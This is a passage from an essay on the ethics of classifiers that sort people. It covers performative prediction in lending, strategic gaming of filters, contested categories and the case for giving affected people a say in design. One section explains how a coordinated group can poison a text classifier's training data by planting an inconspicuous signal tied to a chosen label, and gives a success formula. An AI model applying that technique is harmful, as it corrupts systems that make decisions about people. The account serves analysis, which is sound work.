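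Suppose a lender has two groups of customers, A and B. Before it uses a model, 70% of group A and 30% of group B pay late. The lender then charges more interest to people the model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to pay late, and less to those it rates as safe. For every 10 percentage points by which the predicted rate for a group differs from 50%, the group's actual rate moves 2 points from its original level in the same direction.

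The lender trains its first model on the old records, so the model predicts 70% for group A. That is 20 points above 50%, and the extra interest pushes the actual rate up by 4 points to 74%. The lender retrains the model, which now predicts 74%, and the actual rate rises to 74.8%. The next round produces 74.96%. The figures settle at 75%, where the predicted and actual rates are equal.

| Model | Group A: predicted / actual | Group B: predicted / actual | Average squared error |
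|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old records | 70% / 74% | 30% / 26% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 75% / 75% | 25% / 25% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% / 76.7% | 16.7% / 23.3% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model overstates group A's risk and understates group B's. This lowers its average error by pushing people towards the extremes, where their behaviour is easier to predict. As a result, group A pays more interest and makes more late payments, while group B benefits. The average error does not measure either effect.

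Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data don't change too much when the model does. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, and gives a case in which retraining settles on the worst model available. A lender with a stable model would see nothing wrong, because each new batch of data would confirm the model's predictions.

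Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce performative risk. A builder can learn the patterns in the present population or steer the population to become easier to predict. Past data can't show which future population would be better to live in. Someone has to judge that, and the need for this judgment gives people's goals a role that Hacking's loop does not give them.

In medicine, accuracy can be a poor substitute for that judgement. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) describes models that predict which patients will die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient because of a high score, her death makes the prediction look correct. Other models predict which patients will soon return to hospital. If a high score prompts extra care that keeps a patient well, the prediction looks wrong even though it helped.

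Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, gives a more extreme example. In her mathematical model, each person decides whether to behave well, at some personal cost, knowing how the classifier will treat the signals that good and bad behaviour tend to produce. An ordinary classifier rewards people whose signals suggest good behaviour. The best rule of this kind leads 81% of people to behave well and classifies 78.7% of people correctly. A perverse rule that rewards only people with very bad signals leads just 13% to behave well but classifies 80.1% correctly. It is more accurate because almost everyone behaves the same way. Penn assumes that the classifier's designer knows exactly how people will respond, which no real designer does, so her result shows a risk of maximising accuracy but doesn't predict what would happen in practice.

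People can also change the data on purpose. In strategic classification, they alter the features that a classifier examines in order to get a better outcome. The standard theory supposes that each person picks the altered features x′ that give the highest value of

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where x is what the person started with, f is the benefit of the resulting classification, and c is the cost of making the change. Suppose two commenters each value publication at 5. One can get past an abuse filter by replacing an insult, at a cost of 1, and does so. The other wrote a friendly comment in a dialect that the filter tends to flag, and would have to rewrite it entirely at a cost of 8. She gives up. The filter has silenced the harmless commenter and taught the rude one to be careful.

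The theory assumes that people know the classifier's rule and calculate perfectly, but real people do neither reliably. This assumption can harm them, because a builder who expects perfect calculation tends to choose very demanding rules. The theory covers both cheating and real improvement, since a borrower may raise her score by hiding debts or by paying them off.

None of this mathematics fully describes Hacking's loop, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge. In their framework the mix of cases changes but the categories stay the same, whereas in Hacking's story the meaning of the diagnosis changed along with the patients. The basic framework also assumes that a given model always produces the same population, however often people have used it before. After ten years on television, a diagnosis would probably not have the effect it had at first.

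Performative prediction is a weak way to distinguish classifying people from other prediction, because many of its examples don't classify anyone. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and fill it up. Predictions of share prices affect trading and therefore prices. The effect also varies with the power of whoever makes the prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, in a simple economic model, a monopoly has the greatest power to steer people, and two companies offering perfectly interchangeable services have none. A borrower who can easily go elsewhere is less exposed to one lender's mistakes, but having many lenders doesn't help her if they all buy the same score.

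### Whose categories?

As Schnoebelen noted, every set of categories favours one point of view. Bowker and Star, the sociologists he follows here, consider this unavoidable and not necessarily bad (*Sorting Things Out*, 1999). But they call it an ethical choice, and a dangerous one, because categories help decide who gets a job or a visa, and few people notice them once they are built into forms and databases.

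In one example, two clerks enter records into a large database. One regards abortion as a crime and leaves it out of the medical data, while the other regards it as a routine procedure and includes it. A third person who later counts abortions for a court case cannot see that the clerks disagreed. The labels in a classifier's training data can likewise hide disagreements among the people who assigned them.

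Programs that guess from a text whether its writer is male or female can also be wrong about people in a way that no test records. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, of whom 970 describe themselves as men or women and 30 as neither. The builders leave the 30 out of the test because the program has no label for them. The program correctly labels 873 of the other 970, and the builders report an accuracy of 90%. Across all 1,000 members the accuracy would be 87.3%, and even a program that labeled all 970 correctly would reach only 97%.

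A third category would fix the arithmetic, but some members may not want anyone to sort them by gender at all. Bowker and Star suggest asking of any label whether the person chose it, who can remove it, and whether its effects are reversible. The program overrides the choice of a member who leaves her gender off her profile, and she can't remove the label if she doesn't know she has it. An advertiser may still find the program useful, because 87% is enough for deciding which razors to show. But a woman who concealed her gender to avoid harassment would be far more concerned about correct guesses than wrong ones.

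Categories for things other than people can also be contested. Bowker and Star argue that some people gained and others lost when American consumers and companies settled on VHS tapes over Betamax, and that the same happens when farmers adopt standard types of seed. Grammarians disagree about whether "my" is a pronoun or a determiner, so even building a part-of-speech tagger involves choosing between their views. Some labels for people are fairly uncontroversial, such as whether a borrower made last month's payment on time.

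The people in a category may also disagree with one another about it. In 1997 the US government decided to let people choose more than one race in its official statistics. Many people who identified as multiracial had marched on Washington over the issue, but many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the change, fearing that it would blur distinctions that policy depended on. A disputed category is evidence that somebody made a choice, but it doesn't show who should have made it, and consulting the people concerned may only reveal that they are divided.

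### People can object

Hacking lists ten "engines" that produce new kinds of people. Nine belong to those who do the classifying, such as counting, medicalising and creating norms, and the tenth is resistance by the people classified. His main example is homosexuality, which doctors treated as a medical condition from the late 19th century until gay people took back control of the category. Bowker and Star note that the American Psychiatric Association stopped listing homosexuality as an illness after vigorous lobbying by gay and lesbian advocates.

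These objections were unprompted, and they challenged the category itself rather than the accuracy of the diagnosis. A psychiatrist could have identified gay men without error and still been wrong to call them ill. Clouds and nouns can't object to how they are classified, and although a dog can resist its trainer, it can't argue that "domestic animal" is the wrong category.

Objectors can even work through the training data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe people who agree to put the same inconspicuous signal into their texts, such as a slight change of syntax, and to attach a label of their choice. The builder's next model then learns to associate the two. If a fraction α of the population takes part, and the signal occurs by chance in a fraction ξ of ordinary texts, the group gets the label it wants with a probability of at least

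1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

If 1% of people take part and the signal appears in one ordinary text in 10,000, this is 1 − 0.0001 × 99, or about 99%. The result assumes that the builder learns the patterns in the data perfectly, though weaker versions hold without that assumption. A small, organised group may therefore have influence over a classifier out of proportion to its size.

But being able to influence a classifier doesn't give someone a legitimate claim over it. Spammers could use the same technique to get their messages through, and most people would want the builder to stop them. A loan applicant has a stronger claim than a spammer because the lender's decision can damage her life without good reason. She has that claim even if she never learns that a program scored her. An infant has claims against a hospital that misclassifies him, even though he can't express them. The innocent men whom a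 criminality classifier would flag have a claim not to be treated as suspects, although their faces don't change in response to the label.

Another difficulty is that people can have such claims when the thing being classified isn't a person. A flood map classifies land, but it can raise a family's insurance premium and make their house hard to sell. The family has as much reason to complain about a mistake as someone with an unfairly low credit score. So the important distinction is whether someone uses a prediction to act on people, whatever the prediction is about. Classifiers of people are nearly always used this way, which is probably why they look like a special case.

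### Five systems compared

Real systems differ a good deal on these points, as a rough comparison shows.

| System | Do the cases respond? | Does the output change what it predicts? | Are the categories disputed? | Who might have a claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | No | Hardly | A little, as in what counts as a severe storm | People who rely on a warning |
| Part-of-speech tagger | No | Hardly | Yes, mainly by grammarians | Few people, unless another system acts on the tags |
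| Spam filter | Yes, senders quickly reword | Yes, it changes what spammers send | A little, as with unwanted newsletters | Honest senders, and people who miss their mail |
| Abuse filter | Yes, commenters reword or leave | Yes, to some extent | Yes, strongly | Commenters and the targets of abuse |
| Credit score | Yes, borrowers change their habits or hide debts | Yes, through interest rates | Somewhat: "paid late" is clear, "creditworthy" less so | Applicants |

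Spam is the hardest case for the view that people who respond to being classified have a right to be consulted. Spammers adapt to classifiers faster and more cleverly than most people, but their goal of reaching unwilling recipients gives them no say in the design. The builder has a better reason to consult a small charity whose newsletter keeps landing in the junk folder.

A weather forecast doesn't classify people, and a storm doesn't respond to it, but people still have a stake in when forecasters issue warnings. Warning at a lower threshold will lead more people to leave their homes unnecessarily, while waiting for more certainty will sometimes mean warning them too late. Residents may have strong views about that choice, and some, such as those without a car, may know things about evacuating that a meteorologist doesn't.

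A duty to ask people therefore doesn't require that they respond to a label or that a prediction changes them, and neither fact alone creates the duty. Both effects are matters of degree, as is disagreement over a category. But both effects give builders practical reasons to talk to people. A lender can't learn from old data how borrowers will react to a new score, for example, although it might learn more from a careful experiment than from interviews.

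People can have a claim to fair treatment, which is a difference in kind because clouds and nouns can't have claims. Of the four differences, it is the only one that could support a duty to the people being classified. That duty would be stronger where the output can do serious harm and people can't go elsewhere, as with a credit score that every lender uses. Even then, a claim to fair treatment isn't automatically a claim to be asked what you want. A lender could meet the claim to fair treatment by testing its model thoroughly and correcting its mistakes, without ever finding out what its applicants want.

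## Are affected people owed a say, and who are they?

A builder can owe it to affected people to weigh their interests, to give them a say, or both. Weighing their interests means considering how the classifier would affect them when deciding how to build it. Giving them a say means letting them comment on the design while their views can still change it. Parents weigh a baby's interests without giving the baby a say. A company that invites comments on a design it has already settled doesn't give people a say either.

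Few people deny the first duty where a classifier can do serious harm. The second is more demanding and needs its own argument.

### How far weighing can go

*Principled Frameworks for Evaluating Ethics in NLP Systems* describes a utilitarian way to weigh interests. For each of the N decisions a classifier makes, someone assigns a gain or penalty u, and the system's moral worth is the total:

u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N

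A builder doesn't have to consult anyone to act ethically. She acts ethically if she can rationally believe that no other design has a higher expected total, even if she turns out to be wrong.

In the comment section described earlier, a higher threshold cut the number of wrongly flagged people from 49 to 10 but raised the number of missed abusive comments from 2 to 8. If a wrong flag counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed abusive comment counts as w units, the total harm is 49 + 2w at the lower threshold and 10 + 8w at the higher one. The totals are equal when w is 6.5, so a builder who thinks a missed abusive comment is more than 6.5 times as bad as a wrong flag should keep the lower threshold.

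This calculation treats everyone impartially, but it doesn't set the value of w. A builder could take that value from research on the effects of abuse, from an ethicist or from her own judgement. She could also ask commenters and the targets of abuse, and people who believe those affected are owed a say think she must.

### Consent

One reason for that duty is respect for autonomy, a person's right to make the decisions that directly concern her. Prabhumoye, Boldt and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, apply this principle to language processing through informed consent. Informed consent requires that a person know enough about what someone proposes to do to her, including the likely consequences, and that she decide for herself, based on that information, to allow it.

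Prabhumoye and colleagues' examples concern people who use a system. Someone who writes to a Japanese schoolteacher through a translation program relies on the program to choose words on her behalf. "Mr." would usually become "-san", but the respectful form for a teacher is "-sensei", and the wrong choice could cause offence. If the program can't determine which form she needs, it should notify her and let her choose. Prabhumoye and colleagues accept that consent is often implicit, as when a patient goes to a doctor for routine treatment. But relying on implicit consent can undermine a person's autonomy when she hasn't been told what will happen and wouldn't reasonably expect it.

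For programs that flag objectionable posts, they use a different principle, under which an action is wrong if it would fail to achieve its purpose once everyone did it for the same reasons. If every site used a filter that looked only at surface wording, hateful users would learn to rephrase their abuse and the filters would become pointless. This principle gives a builder a reason to make a better filter, but no reason to give a say to the people whose posts it flags.

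They don't explain why they drop consent, but one reason is obvious. If a site could classify only people who agreed to it, someone who wrote a threat could avoid the filter by refusing consent.

Consent also differs from a say in the design, since a patient can refuse an operation but doesn't help to plan it. A lender could seek applicants' consent without holding a design workshop, by telling them that it scores their writing and letting them decline. For refusal to be a real option, the lender would need another way to assess them, such as a decision by a member of staff.

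### Justifiability to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a different test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his view, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Anyone whom a proposed rule would burden has an objection to it, which must be weighed against other individuals' objections to the alternatives.

Scanlon's test generally doesn't add small burdens together, as a utilitarian would. So under it, fifty commenters who each lose a minute to a mistaken warning don't jointly outweigh one person who receives a death threat. The test can also favour the commenter, since someone who loses the account he earns his living from to a false positive may have a stronger complaint than any one of the thousands of readers the filter protects from a rude word.

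A builder who follows Scanlon therefore needs a reason she could offer to people in every position the classifier creates. She can look for one without consulting them, because the test is what people could reasonably reject, which may differ from what they do reject. Scanlon considers the reasons people in a given position generally have, rather than what particular people prefer. The builder would need to ask people only if she couldn't otherwise tell what burdens they would bear.

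In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) describe an argument for participation in setting the rules that should govern AI systems in general. If a builder could prove that a rule was right, the proof would justify it to everyone. But reasonable people disagree about which reasons matter, how much they matter, and whether such questions have correct answers at all. Steingrüber and Baum call the result a "justificatory gap". Supporters of participation hope to fill it politically, by letting people help make the rule and so giving them reason to accept it.

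Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of this argument appeals to coercion, and that it has to establish four things:

- The system can really coerce people.
- The coercion would otherwise be illegitimate.
- Participation would make it legitimate.
- Experts could not make it legitimate on their own.

The argument that affected people are owed a say is much stronger for a program that decides whose benefits a government office will investigate than for a newspaper's comment filter, because a commenter can usually post somewhere else.

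### The all-affected principle

Democratic theory supports a say for affected people more directly through the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, a collection of Roman law: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." Many people credit the modern version to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it very likely the best general principle for deciding whom a democracy should include.

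Dahl also saw that giving affected people a say has strange consequences. If people should have influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them, those who pay more tax might deserve more of a voice. A friend in Latin America suggested to him, half seriously, that people there should take part in American elections, which had profound effects on their country. In an influential 2007 article, Robert Goodin accepted such consequences, arguing that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

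A builder's obligations under the principle depend on what counts as influence. It could mean a vote, a chance to speak at a meeting, or membership of a union that negotiates on one's behalf. Fung and Gray also mention a weaker, passive form, in which decision makers only have to review how their decisions affect people's interests. On that reading, a builder could satisfy the principle by weighing people's interests carefully, so the duty to give them a say would add nothing to the duty to consider their interests.

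The principle doesn't have to give everyone equal influence. Parent-teacher associations give parents more influence over schools than neighbours have. A forum might likewise give more influence to someone it could ban than to someone who occasionally reads it.

A narrower rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a vote only to people subject to the law. In a comment section, it would give a say to commenters, who have to obey the site's rules, but not to a woman they threaten if she has no account there. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct the most credible version of this principle for actual laws and conclude that it still has serious difficulties. They suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle. The threatened woman's exclusion is a good reason to prefer the all-affected principle for an abuse filter too.

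### Why not leave it to experts?

Someone who trusts experts can agree that every affected person's interests matter without agreeing that each person is owed a say. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, cite Sune Holm's argument that the legitimacy of using algorithms to help decide which patients to refer depends entirely on the procedure's accuracy and fairness. On this view, a patient who needs a specialist loses nothing by having no say in the program's design, as long as it refers patients like her reliably and works equally well for other groups.

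Experts have other advantages. They can study thousands of patients, including those a consultation would miss because they would never come to a meeting, and can usually judge a threshold without a personal stake in it.

One reply is that large groups judge better than experts. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, because a majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among 3 is right 64.8% of the time, and among 101 about 98%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among 101 is right about 2% of the time.

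Steingrüber and Baum doubt that the theorem helps much. Real voters almost never satisfy its original assumptions. Theorists have weakened these, but someone would still have to show that the weaker ones hold in the case at hand. Experts could also vote among themselves. And the theorem assumes that a correct answer exists, which supporters of participation say we can't be sure of.

Wielinga and Buijsman argue that developers who want to relate to the people affected by a system as equals have to listen to them, even if listening doesn't improve the system. They follow the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, for whom people suffer domination when others can set the conditions of their actions and they have no such power in return, so even an accurate and kind expert can dominate them.

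Wielinga and Buijsman also appeal to research on courts and other authorities, which finds that people care about having a chance to be heard and about whether the decision maker seems willing to consider their needs. In a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, groups of people used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Explaining how the algorithm worked didn't make it seem fairer to them, but letting them discuss and change the result did, even though 80% of the groups kept the original result.

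Wielinga and Buijsman accept that the participants may have discovered that no better division was available. More worryingly, a company could win approval by holding discussions that change nothing. The experiment is decent evidence that people like having control, but it can't show that they are owed it. The argument about domination has to show that without the experiment's help, and it will persuade only someone who already thinks that equal standing matters apart from results.

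Experts and affected people could also divide the work. Steingrüber and Baum split setting a rule into three tasks: identifying the relevant reasons, judging their strength and combining them into a verdict. In one arrangement they describe, the public supplies reasons, and experts add any that are missing or veto particular ones. For an abuse filter, commenters and targets of abuse could explain how each kind of error hurts them, while engineers measure how often it happens.

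### Why not leave it to elected bodies?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks it is a mistake to look to either experts or affected groups for legitimacy. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), he raises five objections to the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment.

First, he thinks AI creates no special need for democratic approval. According to Wielinga and Buijsman, he argues that AI never pervasively affects people's lives by itself, because it always belongs to an institution that already has the power to do so. For example, a benefits office could refuse claims before it bought any software.

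Second, participation duplicates what government already does. A country that has outlawed discrimination in lending has already set, through its elected representatives, an important limit on how lenders may score people.

Third, participation takes time, money and connections, which the most marginalised people often lack. A process meant to help them can therefore unjustly favour people who have all three.

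His fourth objection is that participation is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own. A panel that a bank convenes to discuss its scoring model, for example, probably won't ask whether the government should offer cheap loans instead.

Finally, he thinks it is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to demand it. Applicants who suffer discrimination from a hiring program need the discrimination to stop, and a vote might not stop it.

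Himmelreich accepts democratic control of AI. He wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic so that existing bodies make better collective decisions. Someone with a complaint about her credit score might then turn to a regulator that answers to parliament, instead of having to attend a meeting at each lender. The regulator could act for every borrower at once.

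Wielinga and Buijsman answer most of these objections. They point out that social networks and search engines owe their reach to their algorithms, so the algorithms aren't just additions to institutions that were already powerful. Laws also leave many important choices open. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text wouldn't mean that voters had approved replacing translators with AI. Dutch municipal officials have developed algorithmic systems without a policy decision by politicians. Even when elected politicians do decide, they may neglect a minority.

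Wielinga and Buijsman partly agree with Himmelreich about the burdens of participation. They propose paying participants and recording what they say, so that anyone can check whether it had an effect. They would also focus participation on whether and how an organisation should use a system, because participating in technical design takes more work and tends to benefit the system's owner more than the participants. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that eight common sceptical arguments about democratising AI rest on misconceptions, though they allow that it may have drawbacks.

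Taken alone, the reply about gaps in the law would require consultation almost everywhere, because every law leaves gaps. Nobody thinks a restaurant must consult the public about everything that food safety rules don't cover. The reply is more convincing where a gap leaves someone free to make a serious decision about people who can't go elsewhere. Even then, consultation isn't the only remedy. If Dutch officials built a fraud detector that no politician had approved, the city council could vote on it, which is roughly what Himmelreich would want.

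His position works less well across borders. A newspaper in Kenya might use an abuse filter built in California. Kenya's parliament can regulate the newspaper, but it has little influence over how the filter's builders define abuse, and Kenyan commenters can't vote in American elections.

### Prison terms and the decision to publish

Elected bodies usually act after researchers have built and published their work. Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) ask in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* who should decide which uses of language processing are acceptable.

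Their test case is a paper from a leading language-processing conference in 2019. The researchers trained a model on a large collection of Chinese court cases to predict the prison term for each charge against a defendant, then used those terms to predict the total sentence. They suggested that judges could use the model to check one another's decisions. The collection left out defendants' first names but kept surnames and other identifying details. The paper mentioned no ethical review and no contact with defendants or court officials.

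Leins and colleagues go through several possible deciders:

- **Conference reviewers** had no rule in 2019 that let them judge a paper's ethics. The following year's call for papers allowed them to reject one on ethical grounds.
- **The professional association** for the field could act as a gatekeeper, but Leins and colleagues doubt that it should or that it has the resources.
- **Companies** can restrain themselves. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months while it studied possible misuse, but this was voluntary, and many organisations couldn't afford to do the same.
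- **Governments** can intervene. The Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could publish his work on making bird flu spread between ferrets. France has restricted the algorithmic analysis of judges' decisions, with a penalty of up to five years in prison.

Leins and colleagues leave the question open. They favour a standard document describing each new dataset and suggest that researchers could assess the risks of the models they release. They also suggest that decisions about human freedom may be too serious for an algorithm to inform at all.

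None of these deciders answers to the defendants. Leins and colleagues ask whether anyone told the defendants about the data collection, but they say it is the legal authorities whose involvement would have helped. The case also has two groups of defendants with different interests. Those in the training data have already been sentenced and mainly risk exposure, while future defendants risk longer prison terms.

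### Who is affected by an abuse filter?

Value-sensitive design, a widely used approach to building technology, defines a stakeholder as anyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it. In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) test such definitions by following them to their logical conclusions, and find that this one would admit clear bad actors, such as the owners of for-profit prisons, to the design process. They argue that the definition gives no reason to exclude prison owners, though they don't think researchers actually invite them.

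An abuse filter on a news site affects at least six groups.

| Group | What they stand to lose | Can the builder find them? |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of comments | A post, an audience or an account | Yes, through their accounts |
| Targets of abuse | Safety, or the ability to take part | Partly, since some have no account and some have already left |
| Readers | Civil discussion if the filter is too weak, worthwhile comments if it is too strict | Only some, because many never log in |
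| Moderators | Time, peace of mind and perhaps their jobs | Yes, through their employer |
| People whose posts trained it | Privacy, and control over how others use their words | Rarely |
| People affected when its output feeds another system | Depends on the other system | Often not until later |

Many people belong to several of these groups. A woman who argues about politics under her own name may be an author, a reader and a target on the same day. She may want a strict filter for the replies she receives and a lenient one for her own jokes.

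The last two groups are easy to forget. People whose posts trained the filter may never visit the site that uses it. Their posts may come from a forum that closed years ago, but they still affect what the filter treats as abuse. The last row includes the speakers of African-American English whom Perspective affected through language models' training data, many of whom will never have posted on a site that used Perspective.

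How much of a say each person should have depends on more than whether the classifier affects them. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) lists four criteria for identifying stakeholders: power, legitimacy, urgency and harm. On harm and urgency, someone who receives threats every day has a much stronger claim than a casual reader. The filter also affects people who send threats, but their wish to keep threatening people has little legitimacy, because they could hardly justify it to anyone else. They can still object to losing an account because of a false positive.

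Power is a stranger criterion. It makes sense for a builder who needs the cooperation of people who could block the project, such as publishers. But using it to decide what people are owed favors those who already have power and least need a builder to give them more.

### The boundary problem

Even a careful list of affected people can't settle who should take part, because who is affected depends on the classifier's design. Suppose a forum is choosing between a filter that removes only threats and one that also removes slurs. Some gay members use reclaimed slurs as friendly greetings. The second filter would probably remove some of these greetings, while the first would not.

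If only affected people may help choose the filter, the forum can't tell whom to invite until the filter has been chosen. It might first invite the people a threats-only filter would affect. But they could decide to filter slurs too, which would affect the forum's gay members, whom nobody had consulted.

Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. The gay members would then be invited whichever filter the forum later chose. But someone also has to draw up the list of possible decisions. If another member proposes filtering religious insults, or comments in other languages, more people would have to be included. Nearly anything could go on the list, so the group grows until it includes almost everyone, which is how Goodin arrived at a worldwide vote.

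A forum can't consult everyone in the world about its comment section. It could list the options it is seriously considering, including having no filter, invite people who would be badly affected by at least one of them, and widen the group if a new option appears. This is workable, but whoever writes the list still has a lot of control over who gets invited. Some democratic theorists therefore want the all-affected principle to cover power over the agenda as well as the final decision.

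*The Only Way is Ethics* (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) advises builders to identify stakeholders before development begins, so that these people can help shape the technology or object to it. It notes that the people a model is used on, such as migrants, often have little power over its design. But a builder can't identify everyone affected in advance. When Jigsaw launched Perspective, for example, it could hardly have known which developers would later use it to filter training data.

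Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the all-affected principle that suits such cases. It can serve as a "democratic tripwire", signaling that somebody should investigate when a decision is hurting people who have no influence over it. Investigators might conclude that these people need a vote, or only that someone is violating a right they already have. For a builder, this would mean taking complaints from people outside the original group and being willing to reconsider the design in response.

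### Speaking for others

Some affected people can't take part, and others don't want to. A stand-in, such as a parent, a caseworker or a charity, may then speak for them. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used such stand-ins.

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several ways to judge representatives, including whether they are accepted by the people they represent, whether they resemble those people and whether they advance their interests. These criteria can conflict. Wielinga and Buijsman point out that members of a group may more readily accept representatives they elected, while a lottery may produce representatives who are more like them.

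A caseworker who speaks for benefit claimants may do badly on all three tests. Claimants didn't choose her, she has a salary, and she may like a program that reduces her workload even if it wrongly stops some payments. She may still know things a single claimant doesn't, such as which mistakes keep happening. That makes her a useful witness to how the program works, but it doesn't entitle her to accept its errors on the claimants' behalf.

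Wielinga and Buijsman think substitutes for direct participation are necessary when builders can't adequately reward people for taking part, and useful alongside it otherwise. Their example is an unemployment benefits agency, many of whose clients are too unwell to work and so can't be expected to work on committees. Officials could get to know such clients informally and learn about their lives. But Wielinga and Buijsman think effective representation will usually require some affected people to take part themselves. Outsiders often misjudge what people want, and being represented by someone else doesn't give people the standing they are owed under the argument about domination.

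Insisting on direct participation can be unfair too. Wielinga and Buijsman cite the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who warns that institutions can exploit marginalised people by repeatedly asking them to explain their experience for the institutions' benefit. She compares this to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will have ramps. People may also feel unable to refuse an invitation to take part when it comes from an office that controls their income.

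In practice, the people a system judges take part less often than the people who use it. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined how 37 AI projects with some form of participation had recruited people. Projects could involve more than one group. Twenty-four involved people who would use the system's outputs, and 23 involved people who supplied or labelled data. Only 14 involved decision subjects, the people the system would make decisions about.

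AI researchers or practitioners started the recruitment in 24 projects, and participants did so in 5. The most common method was recruiting through organisations such as charities, universities and employers, which 22 projects did. Ten used personal networks. Twenty projects didn't document how they had recruited at least one of their groups.

Kim and colleagues chose the projects to cover many kinds of participation, so the figures don't show how common each kind is. They also define participation very broadly. One project is ImageNet, a huge collection of pictures labelled by online workers, and few people would think those workers had a say in anything. But even among these 37 projects, all participatory in some sense, most didn't involve the people their systems would judge, so AI projects in general probably involve them even less.

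Kim and colleagues also interviewed five researchers, and all of them relied heavily on personal contacts. Cold calls had mixed results. One interviewee described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting any collaborations. Another thought some refusals came from mistrust of universities over their past treatment of the community, but kept making cold calls because relying on existing contacts meant talking to "the same people with the same interests".

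Going through an organisation solves some of these problems, since a trusted charity already knows the people a researcher wants to meet. But the charity then has a lot of influence over who the researcher meets, and people with no connection to any organisation are easy to miss. One interviewee's team left out a whole group of stakeholders because getting approval to include them could have added years to the study. The interviewee regretted this and thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

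## Why ask people, instead of inferring or imagining their goals?

Finding and talking to affected people takes time and money, so a builder may hope to learn what they want by studying their behaviour, imagining herself in their place, or having a language model answer as they would. Schnoebelen wants builders to talk to people, but he offers little evidence that these alternatives are worse.

*Automatically disadvantaged?* (Max Planck Society, 2025) describes a pilot in which Amsterdam's benefits office scored applications for signs of fraud. Suppose the builder of such a system wants to know what one claimant thinks of it.

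| Source | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Her behaviour | She applied, and she appealed when the office refused her | Whether she would have avoided the scoring if she could |
| Someone else's imagination | She probably needs money soon and doesn't want anyone to accuse her of fraud | How she weighs one against the other, and anything that wouldn't occur to an outsider |
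| A language model's simulation | How people who fit her description tend to answer surveys | How she differs from them |
| Her own statements | What she wants, and why | Aims she has given up, and effects of the scoring that she doesn't know about |

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. Choices have an advantage over statements because choosing means giving something up. A borrower may say in a survey that she values her privacy, then let a lender read her messages for a slightly cheaper loan. The lender could reasonably conclude that privacy matters less to her than she said.

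That conclusion follows only if people have a real alternative. If every lender demands to read a borrower's messages, she agrees because she needs a loan. Similarly, most people who claim benefits would apply whether software or a member of staff decided their claim.

Applying to an office that uses the software reveals little about whether a claimant accepts it. Suppose a builder thinks she is equally likely to accept the software or object to it. If 95% of those who accept it apply, and so do 90% of those who object, seeing her apply raises the chance that she accepts it from 50% to only 51%. Now suppose the office lets applicants choose between the software and a human, and that 80% of those who accept the software choose it, along with 10% of those who object. Seeing her choose the software raises the chance to 89%. The office's records also leave out people who were too worried about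 an accusation of fraud to apply.

Having many options on paper doesn't solve this. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) examines how San Francisco assigned children to schools. From 2011, families ranked as many of the district's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm followed the rankings as far as places allowed. The district gave priority to children from the neighbourhoods with the lowest-performing schools. Most of these children got their first choice, but many still went to under-served schools.

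In interviews, parents described constraints that anyone who saw only the rankings could mistake for these families' preference for those schools. The district had few school bus routes, so a parent without a car, or without time to travel with her child, couldn't use a good school across the city. The district had hoped for diverse classrooms, but the families' rankings were themselves segregated, and in 2018 its board voted to redesign the system.

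Behaviour is still useful for finding problems. If claimants with irregular wages win most of their appeals, the software is probably misreading irregular wages, even if no claimant has noticed the pattern. But the appeals wouldn't show whether claimants would prefer a better program or no program.

### Imagining someone else's goals

The premortem that Schnoebelen recommends works only if builders can imagine other people's lives, and he doubts that privileged builders do this well. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) tested a similar doubt in three surveys with 3,249 participants. They asked about software that decides welfare applications faster than public servants but wrongly refuses more people.

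The first survey had 987 American participants, representative of the country in age, sex and ethnicity. About a fifth were claiming welfare benefits. Participants read that public servants took eight weeks to decide an application, and that an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but make 5% to 30% more wrongful refusals. For each of the 36 combinations, they gave a rating from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). About half answered from their own position. Among the rest, claimants had to answer as non-claimants would, and vice versa.

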